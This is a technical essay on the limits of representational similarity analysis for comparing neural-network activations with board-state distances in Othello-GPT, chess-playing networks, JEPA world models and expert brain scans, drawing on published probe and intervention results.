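Ply is an easy confound to identify, but Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, argue that complicated inputs also contain unknown confounds, which regression cannot remove. They demonstrate the problem with two artificial systems that process points on a plane. The similarity of two inputs depends on the straight-line distance between them in one system, and only on the angle between them as seen from the origin in the other.

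When the inputs formed two clusters that were far apart and in different directions, the systems' matrices were highly correlated. Dujmović and colleagues call this the mimic effect. With another set of clusters, for which distance and angle did not correspond, the correlation was low. They call this dependence on the choice of inputs the modulation effect. They also found both effects with recordings from monkey and human brains. A later workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, again warns that high scores are easy to obtain between systems that classify objects differently.

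This criticism also applies to games, but a researcher can generate new boards and test a hypothesis on several sets with different confounds. A score that stays high on every set is much harder to attribute to a confound.

### Information that barely affects distance

A network can represent the state perfectly and still score close to zero. Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, prove this with a simple construction. Suppose the activations have k coordinates that are unrelated to the state and d coordinates that each equal a state variable multiplied by α. All the state variables and unrelated coordinates are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. A linear decoder can recover the state exactly by dividing the last d coordinates by α. The squared distance between two activations is

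A + α²B,

where A comes from the unrelated coordinates and B is the squared distance between the states. The difference between two independent values with variance 1 has variance 2, and its square has variance 8. The variances of A and B are therefore 8k and 8d, and the Pearson correlation between the squared activation distance and B is

8α²d / √[(8k + 8α⁴d) × 8d] = 1 / √(1 + k/(α⁴d)).

As α approaches 0, so does the correlation, but the decoder remains perfect. The next table shows this for 192 coordinates, two of which encode an agent's position.

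| α | Accuracy of the best linear decoder | Correlation of squared distances |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Perfect | 0.001 |
| 1 | Perfect | 0.10 |
| 3 | Perfect | 0.68 |
| 5 | Perfect | 0.93 |

Even when each position coordinate varies as much as each of the others (α = 1), the correlation is only 0.10, because there are 190 other coordinates.

Hu and colleagues call a direction's average contribution to the squared distance its metric leverage. It equals twice the variance of the activations in that direction. A probe can compensate for low variance with a large weight, but Euclidean distance weights all directions equally.

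Hu and colleagues measured the gap in LeWorldModel (LeWM), the network from the TwoRoom experiments, and in DINO-WM. Both predict the results of actions, but DINO-WM uses features from a pretrained image network. The five tasks were pushing a block into position (Push-T), moving a two-joint arm (Reacher), moving a block with a gripper (Cube), and navigating each of two mazes. For each task, they computed the Spearman correlation between squared latent distances and squared distances between the relevant state variables. They also trained linear probes to predict those variables, and the probe columns give the average share of variance explained.

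| Task | Probe, LeWM | Probe, DINO-WM | Distance correlation, LeWM | Distance correlation, DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.923 | 0.867 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Reacher | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Cube | 0.811 | 0.845 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Two-Room | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| PointMaze | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

In Two-Room, both networks encode the agent's position almost perfectly, but their distance correlations are 0.41 and 0.85. Cube is a less clean example because LeWM's probes failed to recover part of the gripper's rotation. The state distance in the two mazes is the straight-line distance between positions, so these scores don't show whether either network represents the path around a wall.

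Hu and colleagues then added an RSA-like score to LeWM's training objective. Their method, SCALE, samples 4,096 pairs of images at each training step and rewards a high correlation between latent and state distances. As a control, they trained another version of LeWM to predict the state variables through a small extra network. This state-regression control received the same state information but was not rewarded for matching latent distances to state distances.

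Each network planned by trying action sequences and choosing those whose predicted result was closest to the goal in latent space. The success rates are for a search method called iCEM, averaged over two training runs and five limits on the amount of search.

| Task | Distance correlation, regression | Distance correlation, SCALE | Success, LeWM | Success, regression | Success, SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
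| Push-T | 0.18 | 0.77 | 63.9% | 69.1% | 68.3% |
| Reacher | 0.17 | 0.53 | 78.8% | 80.0% | 81.4% |
| Cube | 0.03 | 0.56 | 64.3% | 68.4% | 70.8% |
| Two-Room | 0.41 | 0.77 | 82.5% | 83.3% | 92.7% |
| PointMaze | 0.52 | 0.80 | 80.9% | 78.7% | 83.4% |

State regression barely changed the distance correlations. SCALE raised them on every task and improved planning by 2.5 to 10.2 percentage points. With another search method, the planning gains ranged from 0.3 to 11.7 points.

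Distances matter directly here because the planner uses them to choose actions. Other factors matter too, since state regression did slightly better than SCALE on Push-T. On the same task, DINO-WM had a distance correlation of 0.70 but succeeded only 51.7% of the time, and its predictions of future states were much less accurate than LeWM's. Othello-GPT has no such planner, so its predictions may be just as accurate even if its activation distances don't match the board.

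### Simple features dominate

Training can produce low leverage without anyone designing it. In 2024, Lampinen and colleagues trained small networks to report two features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard feature about 5%.

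These percentages imply very different RSA scores. If the remaining variance is spread thinly over many directions, a matrix that marks whether two inputs differ in the easy feature would correlate at almost 1 with the squared activation distances. The same kind of matrix for the hard feature would correlate at about 0.1.

In the 2024 experiments, two networks that both computed odd-or-even features could look less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only simple linear features. This is a problem for noise ceilings, because copies of a network may solve the hard part of a task in incompatible ways. Their low agreement would then be mistaken for noise, and a hypothesis could reach the ceiling while missing what the networks have in common.

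Part of the bias comes from the order in which features are learned. Training on the hard feature first reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. The direction of the bias also depends on the architecture. Some image networks represented colour more strongly than shape, while others did the opposite. In Othello, a network can compute which squares are occupied directly from the list of moves, but it has to track every flip to compute the colours. Occupancy may therefore dominate the activation distances even in a network that represents the colour of every disc.

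### The same behaviour with different distances

Zhou's proof that the distortion score for structural tests depends on the coordinates of the latent space also applies to RSA. If we multiply a network's latent states by any invertible matrix and adjust everything that reads them to undo the change, the network's predictions and the scores it gives to plans stay the same, but the distances between the latent states generally change.

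Suppose, in the rectangle example, we halve the first unit's activations and double the weights that later layers apply to them. The outputs stay the same, but the boards now lie on a rectangle with sides 2 and 3. The flipped-disc score falls from 0.87 to −0.14, and the closing-disc score rises from 0 to 0.93.

Whitened distances avoid this problem because they stay the same under any invertible linear transformation, but they discard information about which differences the network represents most strongly. In practice, transformers limit the problem a little because they repeatedly rescale their activations by overall size, and later weights generally can't exactly undo a stretch in one direction. This doesn't rule out a second network with the same outputs and different distances.

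Symmetry in the inputs causes a related problem. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) describe four artificial neurons that encode a direction on a circle. Each neuron responds most strongly to one direction, and these preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. If the four tested directions match the preferred ones, each activates one neuron, and the activations for all pairs are equally far apart. If all the preferences turn by 45 degrees, the activations for neighbouring directions overlap and become closer, while those for opposite directions do not. The rotated code is just as good as the original for any task that treats all directions alike.

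Othello is symmetric too, so one network could process each game the way another processes that game's reflection. The two networks would predict equally well but could have different distances between their activations for the same set of boards. Their scores will still be the same if the sample contains every board in all four equivalent orientations and the predicted distance doesn't change when both boards are rotated or reflected together (as is true of Hamming distance).

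### What a score can show

An RSA score measures how well one kind of difference between states predicts the distances between a network's activations, for the chosen states and distance measure. Rotating the activations does not change the score, so it provides little information about the form of the code, as *How can deep learning advance computational modeling of sensory information processing?* (2018) cautions.

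One reply to the critics is that very close agreement is still informative. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) finds that pairs of representations with similarity close to 1 almost always support similar accuracy, though many pairs with low similarity do as well. This finding is compatible with the mimic effect because it concerns nearly perfect matches, while a game-based prediction might score 0.3 or 0.6.

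The distances a network learns may also not be arbitrary. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained versions of DINO-WM with different image encoders and checked whether the same states were close neighbours in each. Most versions with transformer encoders became more alike during training, but one with an older convolutional encoder stayed different. So networks may converge on similar distances, though perhaps only within a family of architectures. Comparing close neighbours also doesn't show whether long distances agree.

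Distances can be related to behaviour without being necessary for it. Among networks that Zhou had not trained to match the test distances, those that distorted the distances more also made more planning errors (rank correlation 0.70). This is not evidence that the distortion caused the errors.

It is probably best to interpret a score alongside a probe and an intervention. In the 2024 experiments, Lampinen and colleagues shifted activations along the direction for the hard feature and flipped the network's answer for that feature without changing its answer for the easy one. The hard feature needed a smaller shift because it accounted for less of the variance. A researcher who finds a low score for some property of an Othello board can run the same test. If a probe can read the property and a small shift along its direction changes the predicted moves accordingly, the network uses the property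 even though it hardly affects the distances.

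## What the Othello studies would show under each distance

Researchers have probed Othello-GPT, edited its activations and trained copies of it on altered games. These experiments measured which properties of the board can be read from the activations, at which layers, and whether those properties affect the predicted moves. They did not correlate distances between boards with distances between activations, so there are no RSA scores for the five distances. The conclusions about distances below are inferences from the experiments' measurements, and the correlations between predicted matrices come from the rules of Othello.

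### Discs by colour or by player

Li and colleagues trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which were small two-layer networks, were wrong on only 1.7% of squares at the seventh layer, compared with 26.2% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

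Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", and linear probes then worked almost perfectly. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the same in networks they trained themselves. The table combines their linear probes with the nonlinear probes of Li and colleagues, which used a different copy of the network.

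| Layer | Linear, black/white | Nonlinear, black/white | Linear, mine/yours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7% | 88.7% | 90.8% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 92.5% | 94.8% |
| 4 | 75.7% | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 98.2% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 74.9% | 95.4% | 99.5% |

The two results are compatible. Let m be +1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black if m × t is +1 and white if it is −1. A linear probe can add m and t but cannot multiply them, as a nonlinear probe can.

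These results favour player-relative Hamming distance over the black/white version, at least for pairs of boards with different players to move. The player-relative version usually puts consecutive boards much farther apart, because most discs swap labels when the turn passes. But a network with one strong feature for whose turn it is would also put consecutive boards far apart. A researcher should therefore include a control matrix that marks only whether the same player moves next on both boards.

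High probe accuracy can also come from simpler information than the current board. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) measured how well a decoder could guess each square without working out any flips. The decoder received the move number, whether anyone had played on the square, which player had done so and how long ago. It was right 80% of the time, compared with 74% for the linear black/white probe on the same games. The nonlinear black/white probe reached 89%, which is only 45% of the possible improvement over the decoder. For mine/yours labels, the linear probe achieved 92% of the possible improvement.

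The same control would be useful in RSA. A researcher can replay each game without flipping any discs and compute the Hamming distances between the resulting boards. If these distances predict the activations as well as the true ones do, there is no evidence that the network tracks flips.

### Editing the board inside the network

Probes show what a researcher can read from the activations, but the network may not use that information. To test this, Li and colleagues changed the activations at the last move until the probe's label for one square changed. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. The edit reduced the average from 2.68 errors per board to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game can reach.

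Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding a probe's vector to the activations. Edits that changed a disc's owner left an average of 0.10 errors, and edits that erased a disc left 0.02, compared with about 2.7 without an edit.

Hamming distance corresponds to a code that adds up one vector per square, and these edits fit such a code. Lee and colleagues tested this fit further by changing several squares at once, again with almost no errors. However, they tried many combinations of edit strengths for each test case, which probably explains some of the accuracy. The experiments also do not show whether all squares contribute equally to activation distances, as plain Hamming distance assumes.

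Hazineh and colleagues found that the edits were most effective in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had no apparent effect, although probes could still read the board there. A match with Hamming distance in the last layers would therefore show that the board is still represented, but not that the network still uses it.

### How much of the activations describes the board

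*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* tests whether the network has a second linear copy of the board. The researchers trained a probe for each square after the network's sixth layer, and the probes were 99.4% accurate. They then removed the two directions that each probe used to separate the three labels, and trained new probes on what was left. The new probes were 33% accurate.

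The researchers take this to confirm that the board representation is unique. If so, each square contributes one set of label vectors to the activation distances, which supports a weighted Hamming distance. The 33% figure is a little odd, though, because always guessing the most common label was right 46% of the time in Garg's sample. The second probe may have trained badly, or the researchers may have averaged accuracy over the three labels. The test also would not detect a nonlinear copy.

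The board seems to occupy a fairly small part of the activations. Lee and colleagues approximated their full set of linear probes using fewer dimensions, and got 99% accuracy with 120 dimensions and 85% with 80.

Their tensor-product probe, with its vector r for each square and f for each label, was more economical. It represents a disc on a square by the products of the entries in the two vectors. With 52 numbers per square and 2 per label, it has 104 products and reached 99% accuracy. In this space, the squared distance between two boards is

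Σₛ Σₜ (rₛ · rₜ)(gₛ · gₜ),

where gₛ is the difference between the two boards' label vectors on square s. If the square vectors were perpendicular, only the terms with s = t would remain and the result would be a weighted Hamming distance. Since neighbouring squares have similar vectors, the other terms matter too. The formula gives a researcher another matrix to compare with the activations, but it comes from a probe fitted to the network and not from the rules. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network itself computes tensor products.

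Hu and colleagues' formula gives an RSA score of only 0.48 for a perfect match within 120 of 512 equally varying dimensions. The true score depends on how much the activations vary along the board directions, which probe accuracy does not measure. A researcher could measure this variation by comparing activation distances with and without the dimensions the probe uses.

### Information beyond the current board

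Nanda and colleagues also trained linear probes to detect which discs the last move had flipped. The probes' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 75 to 97 out of 100 across the layers. When the researchers subtracted the "flipped" direction for one disc, the network's predictions fit a board without that flip more closely, averaging 0.49 errors instead of 1.69. So two games that reach the same board can have different activations if their last moves flipped different discs.

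The move lists d3, c3, c4 and c4, c3, d3 allow an even cleaner test. Both end on the same board, and the last move flips the disc on d4 in both, so every distance between states is 0. Any distance between the activations must come from the order of the moves or the square played last, so pairs like this would show how much the move history contributes.

Nanda and colleagues found that a probe could distinguish empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy after only the first layer's attention step. The model needs more layers to compute ownership, so a Hamming distance that counts only occupancy might fit the earliest activations better than one that also counts ownership.

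The weight of each square may also change with depth. In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) broke the activations into simpler features using sparse autoencoders, networks trained to reconstruct activations from a few active features. The most informative features concerned edges and corners in the first layer and increasingly concerned the central squares in the second and fourth.

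Du and colleagues also reported features, mainly in the second to fourth layers, for stable discs, which no later move can flip. These features are weak evidence that the network represents something about the future of the game, because they varied between training runs and the researchers counted any edge disc next to a stable disc as stable. That rule includes some discs that can still be flipped, such as a black disc between a white corner and an empty square.

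Legal moves become prominent in later layers. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* reports that short decision trees over the board describe 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer fairly accurately. Some of these neurons respond when a move becomes legal along a particular diagonal. The match with Jaccard distance should therefore increase from about the sixth layer.

This order may not hold late in the game. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the network sometimes had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than all 64 squares. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough to predict the legal moves when few squares are empty. A researcher should therefore plot scores by layer separately for early and late boards.

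### Comparing networks without fitting a rotation

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. With the full set of random games, every model chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. To compare what the models had learned, they fitted a linear map from one model's final activations to another's. The average cosine similarity after mapping ranged from 69% to 97%, depending on the pair of models, the data and the method.

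However, Yuan and Søgaard used versions trained on only 20,000 games for this comparison. The versions trained on random games still chose illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time, so their similarity cannot be strong evidence that they represent the board accurately. Yuan and Søgaard also matched activations from the same move of the same game, so some of the similarity may come from move number. Their results do not clearly favour any of the five distances.

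Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) tested a more controlled case in *MetaOthello*. They trained one network on both ordinary Othello, which they call Classic, and Iago, a version with the same rules but a different symbol for each square. The probe vectors for corresponding squares and labels had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, no higher than for randomly matched vectors. Rotating one set of vectors to fit the other as closely as possible raised the average to 0.98.

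A rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 adjustable numbers, so fitting one raises the similarity even between randomly matched vectors, which reached 0.68. A second test gives stronger evidence. The researchers fitted a single rotation to activations from matching games and applied it to new Classic games. Applying it at any of the first seven layers made the network predict the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly.

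RSA should find the two games alike without fitting anything. Suppose a and b are the activations for two Classic boards, and a rotation R turns them into the activations for the matching Iago boards. Then

‖Ra − Rb‖² = (a − b)ᵀRᵀR(a − b) = ‖a − b‖²,

because RᵀR is the identity matrix for any rotation. The two activation matrices are therefore identical and correlate at 1. In practice the rotation is only approximate, so the correlation would be somewhat lower. The equality holds for Euclidean and cosine distance. It need not hold for 1 minus correlation, because subtracting each board's average over the units gives a different result after a rotation.

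The researcher has to build a separate matrix for each game. If one matrix contained boards from both games, Hamming distance would predict 0 between a Classic board and its Iago copy, but their activations would probably be far apart.

The Iago result also does not help to choose between the five distances, because changing the symbols leaves all five unchanged, including the number of differing squares and the overlap between legal moves. Separating the distances requires changing the rules.

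### One list of moves, two boards

Chawla and colleagues also trained networks on a game called NoMidFlip, in which a move flips only the two outermost discs it traps. If a move traps three discs in a row, for example, the middle one keeps its colour. Many lists of moves are legal in both Classic and NoMidFlip but leave some discs a different colour in each game.

This allows the board to change while the input stays the same. A researcher could feed the same lists to a network trained only on Classic and to one trained only on NoMidFlip, then subtract one activation matrix from the other. Move number, move history and occupied squares are the same in both games, so distances based on these alone predict a difference of zero for every pair of lists. Hamming distance predicts a difference wherever the change of rules alters the number of squares that differ between two boards. Legal moves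 can also change, so the most useful lists are those where the extra flips change the colours but not the legal moves.

Chawla and colleagues have released networks for both games, but they trained each network only once. Two networks trained on the same game would also have somewhat different activation matrices, so the experiment needs several networks per game to show that the rules caused the difference between the games' matrices.

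They also trained one network on a mixture of both games. In that network, a list of moves that is legal in both games produces a single set of activations for two possible boards. For each square, the researchers compared the difference between the Classic and NoMidFlip probe vectors with the probability that the two boards disagreed there. That probability explained 35% of the variation at the fifth layer, 73% at the sixth and 95% at the eighth. Neither game's Hamming distances are likely to be sufficient for such a network, and a better prediction might combine the two, weighted by how probable each game is given the moves so far.

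In a third game, DelFlank, a move removes the discs it traps instead of flipping them, so the number of discs doesn't always increase by one per move as it does in Othello. DelFlank boards could therefore help separate Hamming distance from move number.

### How similar the predicted matrices are

The starting board and the four boards after Black's first move give ten pairs. The table shows the distances for each group of pairs.

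| Pairs | Number | Black/white Hamming | Mine/yours Hamming | Undirected path | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start and each opening | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| d3 and c4; f5 and e6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Other pairs of openings | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The correlations below are Pearson correlations, which *From Associations to Activations* (2026) also uses to compare such matrices. Each matrix has only two different values, so the calculation is short. Black/white Hamming distance has its higher value on 40% of the pairs, path distance on 60%, and both together on 40%. Their correlation is therefore

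(0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6) / √(0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.16 / 0.24 = 0.67.

| Distances compared | Correlation over ten pairs |
|---|---|
| Black/white Hamming and undirected path | 0.67 |
| Black/white Hamming and legal moves | 0.41 |
| Undirected path and legal moves | −0.41 |
| Mine/yours Hamming and legal moves | 1 |

Changing the disc labels raises the correlation between Hamming distance and legal moves from 0.41 to 1. The distance based on distinguishing sequences also correlates perfectly with legal moves here. The edit distance between move histories is 1 for every pair, so no correlation can be computed.

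These five boards illustrate how the matrices relate, but they are too few to test a network. Othello-GPT can process only the four openings, which do not distinguish Hamming distance from distance based on legal moves.

The twelve boards after two moves make a better example, because the network can process all of them and they give 66 pairs. It is Black's turn on each board, so black/white and mine/yours labels give the same Hamming distances. The correlations are again calculated from the rules.

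| | Hamming | Undirected path | Legal moves | Distinguishing sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undirected path | 0.55 | | | |
| Legal moves | 0.73 | −0.03 | | |
| Distinguishing sequence | 0.54 | −0.13 | 0.93 | |
| Move history | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Move-history distance correlates more strongly with Hamming distance than legal-move distance does. For these boards, move-history distance is exactly half what the Hamming distance would be if no disc ever flipped. A network that recorded only which player had played on each square could therefore produce distances that correlate with the true Hamming distances at 0.79.

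Some pairs of boards separate the hypotheses much better than the overall correlations suggest. The board after d3, c3 differs on four squares from both the board after f5, f6 and the board after d3, e3, so Hamming distance predicts equally close activations for the two pairs. The first pair's histories share no moves, but its legal moves overlap more (a Jaccard distance of 0.67, compared with 0.88). Legal moves therefore predict closer activations for the first pair, while path distance and move history predict closer activations for the second.

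A full test would need many such pairs from later in the game, with the same number of moves played. For each distance, the next table gives the layer profile that the published results suggest, the main confound and the most useful comparison. The profiles are predictions, and the evidence is especially thin for path distance and distinguishing sequences.

| Distance | Predicted layer profile | Main confound | Boards that would help decide |
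|---|---|---|---|
| Hamming, mine/yours | Occupancy matches from the first layer; ownership improves until about the sixth | Move number, and discs as originally placed | The same move lists in networks trained on Classic and NoMidFlip |
| Undirected path | No clear peak; any match is likely to come from shared history | Shared opening moves | Boards one move from the same parent that differ on many squares, against boards from separate openings that differ on few |
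| Legal moves | Rises from about the sixth layer and is highest near the output | The training task itself | Pairs with equal Hamming distance but different overlap in legal moves |
| Distinguishing sequence | Similar to legal moves, perhaps with a better match in the middle layers | Legal moves on the current turn | Pairs with identical legal moves now, some of which differ one move later and others only after several |
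| Move history | Highest in the early layers, then falling | The last move, which is the input at that position | Different move orders that reach the same board, such as d3, c3, c4 and c4, c3, d3 |

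## What the chess studies would show under each distance

Chess, unlike Othello, has published RSA results. Researchers have compared dissimilarity matrices for chess positions with activity in human brains and in an artificial network. Those matrices describe appearance, type of checkmate, number of pieces and engine evaluation, none of which quite matches any of the five distances. Evidence about the five distances again comes from probes and edits. The worked examples below use distances derived from the rules of chess.

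### Forty boards in a brain scanner

Costantino, Bilalic and Op de Beeck (2025), in *Lower-Dimensional, Optimized Representations of High-Level Information in Chess Experts*, scanned the brains of 20 experts and 20 novices as they looked at 40 chess boards. Half of the boards contained a checkmate for the player to find, and each of these was paired with a nearly identical board in which a single pawn spoiled the mate. The experts were rated at least 1800. The novices knew the rules and could recognise checkmate, but had no formal training.

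The researchers built three predicted matrices, each with a distance of 0 between boards with the same label and 1 between all others. The visual matrix assigns 0 only to partner boards. The checkmate matrix divides the boards into two groups of 20, and the strategy matrix groups them by the kind of mate, such as queen and rook or knight and bishop.

This design separates appearance from checkmate well. Only 20 of the 780 pairs have a visual distance of 0, and all 20 have a checkmate distance of 1. The two matrices therefore correlate at −0.16, so a brain region that responded only to appearance would have a slightly negative correlation with the checkmate matrix.

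The visual matrix fitted both groups' brain activity about equally well. The strategy and checkmate matrices fitted the experts' activity better, in areas that included the parietal lobe, premotor cortex and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Lichess' *Science of Chess*, an account of the full study, places the visual matrix's fit mainly in the occipital lobe, which processes vision.

Hamming distance would be a finer test of appearance than the visual matrix. Partners differ on one or two squares, and the visual matrix treats the other 760 pairs as equally different, however many pieces they share. The strategy matrix is also partly visual, because boards with the same kind of mate tend to contain the same pieces.

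A match between the checkmate matrix and activity in premotor cortex could partly reflect button presses. According to Lichess, participants pressed a button whenever a board was better for White than the previous one, and the experts' preferences closely followed the checkmate matrix. An expert who always prefers a mate to a non-mate, and guesses when both boards are mates or neither is, would press the button on about 75% of the mate boards and 25% of the others.

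Costantino and colleagues also found that the experts' activity varied along fewer dimensions than the novices' in most regions. *Low-Dimensional and Optimised Representations of High-Level Information in the Expert Brain*, the full preprint, describes the experts' codes as compact but detailed enough for precise evaluation. A property affects distances more when it accounts for one of a few dimensions than when it accounts for one of many, which could raise the experts' RSA scores. Noisier responses in novices might also explain some of the difference, since noise adds dimensions and lowers correlations.

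### Pixels, pieces and evaluations in a network

Costantino, Gunay and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to an artificial network in an earlier conference paper, *The Effects of Learning on the Representational Geometry of Skilled Chess Players*. The network's first stage converted a picture of a chess board into a list of pieces, and its second stage was a version of AlphaZero that had learned chess from examples.

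The researchers gave the network 5,000 boards, which make about 12.5 million pairs. They built three matrices comparing the boards by pixel similarity, total number of pieces and evaluation by the chess engine Stockfish. They used all three to predict the activation distances at each layer. The early layers mostly reflected the visual properties, and evaluation became more important in later layers.

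Some of this pattern follows from the design. The researchers trained the first stage to convert pixels into pieces, and the last layers they analysed belong to the value head, the part of the network that predicts who will win. A match with evaluation there is unsurprising, as is a match between legal moves and the last layer of Othello-GPT. Matches earlier in the second stage are more informative.

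Piece count is a confound in chess, much as move number is in Othello, so including it in the regression is a useful control. The analysis used ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients and tends to spread weight across correlated matrices. A coefficient therefore doesn't show how much one matrix explains beyond the other two. A researcher could test the distances based on game rules by adding matrices for differing squares and legal moves.

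### Engine-evaluation distance

An engine summarises a position in one number, usually White's advantage measured in pawns. The distance between two positions is then

d(x, y) = |v(x) − v(y)|,

where v is the evaluation. It is better to convert the advantage into an expected result first, with 1 for a White win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a Black win. One simple conversion for an advantage of c pawns is

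v = 1 / (1 + 10^(−c/4)).

Raising White's advantage from 0 to 1 pawn raises v from 0.50 to 0.64, but raising it from 8 to 9 pawns raises v only from 0.990 to 0.994. Without the conversion, the largest distances would come from positions that White is winning by different but equally decisive margins. A forced mate, which has no natural value in pawns, gets a v of 1 or 0.

Evaluation distance is a pseudometric that ignores nearly everything about the board. For example, a position with only two kings is at distance 0 from a crowded but balanced middlegame. Evaluation distance also ignores which moves are good and how hard they are to find. Its value depends on the engine and how long the engine searches, because nobody can compute the exact result of perfect play for most positions.

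If the evaluation is from the point of view of the player to move instead of White, its sign changes after every move, as the labels do in player-relative coding.

Even a network that represents evaluation perfectly may score poorly on this distance. If the evaluation is stored in one of 512 coordinates that are independent and vary equally, Hu and colleagues' formula gives a correlation of 0.04 between the squared distances. High scores are most likely near a value head, where the network no longer needs most other information.

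### Two pairs of positions

In the first pair, White has a king on g1, a rook on e1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a queen on b2, a rook on c2 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7, and White is to move. White's rook checkmates on e8, because Black's own pawns block the king's escape and no black piece can capture the rook or block on f8. The second board is the same except that Black's h-pawn is on h6. There the king can escape the same check by moving to h7, and Black is winning because of the extra queen.

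For the second pair, two games reach the same arrangement of pieces after five moves by each player. Black plays e5, Nc6, Bc5, Nf6 and d6 in both.

| White's move | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pawn to e4 | Pawn to e4 |
| 2 | Knight to f3 | Knight to f3 |
| 3 | Bishop to e2 | Bishop to c4 |
| 4 | Bishop to d3 | King to e2 |
| 5 | Bishop to c4 | King back to e1 |

White can castle on the king's side in the first game but not in the second, because the king has moved. White has 33 legal moves in the first game and 32 in the second. Black has just moved a pawn in both games, so the fifty-move-rule counter is at zero and no earlier position can occur again.

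| Distance | Mate pair | Castling pair |
|---|---|---|
| Squares that differ | 2 | 0 |
| Legal moves (Jaccard) | 0 | 0.03 |
| Shortest distinguishing sequence | γ | 1 |
| Fewest plies from first position to second | 6 | 4 |
| Fewest plies from second position to first | No route | No route |
| Engine evaluation | Nearly 1 | Probably small |

(The path distances ignore the move counters. Such small examples avoid the usual difficulty of finding shortest paths in chess.)

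White has the same 20 legal moves on both boards of the mate pair, so the Jaccard distance is 0. The boards differ one ply later, when the black king can go to h7 on only one of them. The distance based on distinguishing sequences detects this difference but not that it decides the game, since any change in Black's replies would give the same distance. In the castling pair, one extra move out of 33 raises this distance to its maximum.

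*Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) uses a fuller description of a chess state that would distinguish the castling pair. Its networks were trained to predict 75 labels after every move in a game. In addition to the 64 squares, the labels cover the side to move, four castling rights, en passant captures and two move counters. The castling pair differs on two labels, one for each side on which White could castle. The Hamming distance over all 75 labels would therefore be 2, the same as for the mate pair. The move counters would also reintroduce move number as a confound.

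A researcher should check what input the network receives before comparing its activations for the castling pair. A network that receives only the current arrangement of pieces must have identical activations for the two games. If it also receives a few earlier positions, its input can show that the king moved.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) includes two positions with a small Hamming distance and an evaluation distance of 0, but a network's predictions for them differ greatly. The network is from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine. In the first position, White could give checkmate with the queen, but the network ranked a pawn capture higher. When the researchers removed White's pawn on g2, the network selected the mate.

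| Move | Original position | Without the g2 pawn |
|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 28.8% | 91.7% |
| Pawn takes g7 | 35.8% | 0.26% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.61% |

White has a mate in one in both positions, so perfect evaluations would be equal. But the Hellinger distance between the network's two sets of move probabilities is about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching off an internal feature that detects the g2 pawn had nearly the same effect as removing the pawn from the board. A good test of RSA on chess should include positions that the network misjudges, where exact distances may fit its activations poorly.

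### Networks that read lists of moves

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained a 12-layer transformer on 200,000 games written as pairs of squares, such as "f1b5". In some training games, they also added the type of the moving piece before some moves. They then gave the network a game followed by a piece type, such as N for knight, and checked whether it predicted the square of a knight that could move. The network was right 100.0% of the time for the type that moved next in the real game and 99.6% for other types.

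The network was worse at listing a piece's legal moves than at choosing one. Given a piece's starting square, a version trained without piece types chose a legal destination 97.7% of the time. Toshniwal and colleagues also checked as many of its top predictions as the piece had legal destinations, and on average 85.6% of these were legal. They expected the gap because the network learned from people's games, and people choose moves that are sensible, not merely legal.

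Jaccard distance should fit the last layers of a chess network less well than those of the main Othello-GPT, which was trained on random games. A distance between the probabilities of human moves should fit the chess network's last layers better than Jaccard distance does.

The network also needed the history of the game. When Toshniwal and colleagues limited each layer to the previous 50 symbols, or about 25 plies, accuracy on legal destinations fell from 97.7% to 95.8%, and with a smaller training set from 92.9% to 86.0%. Move history is therefore a necessary control in chess too.

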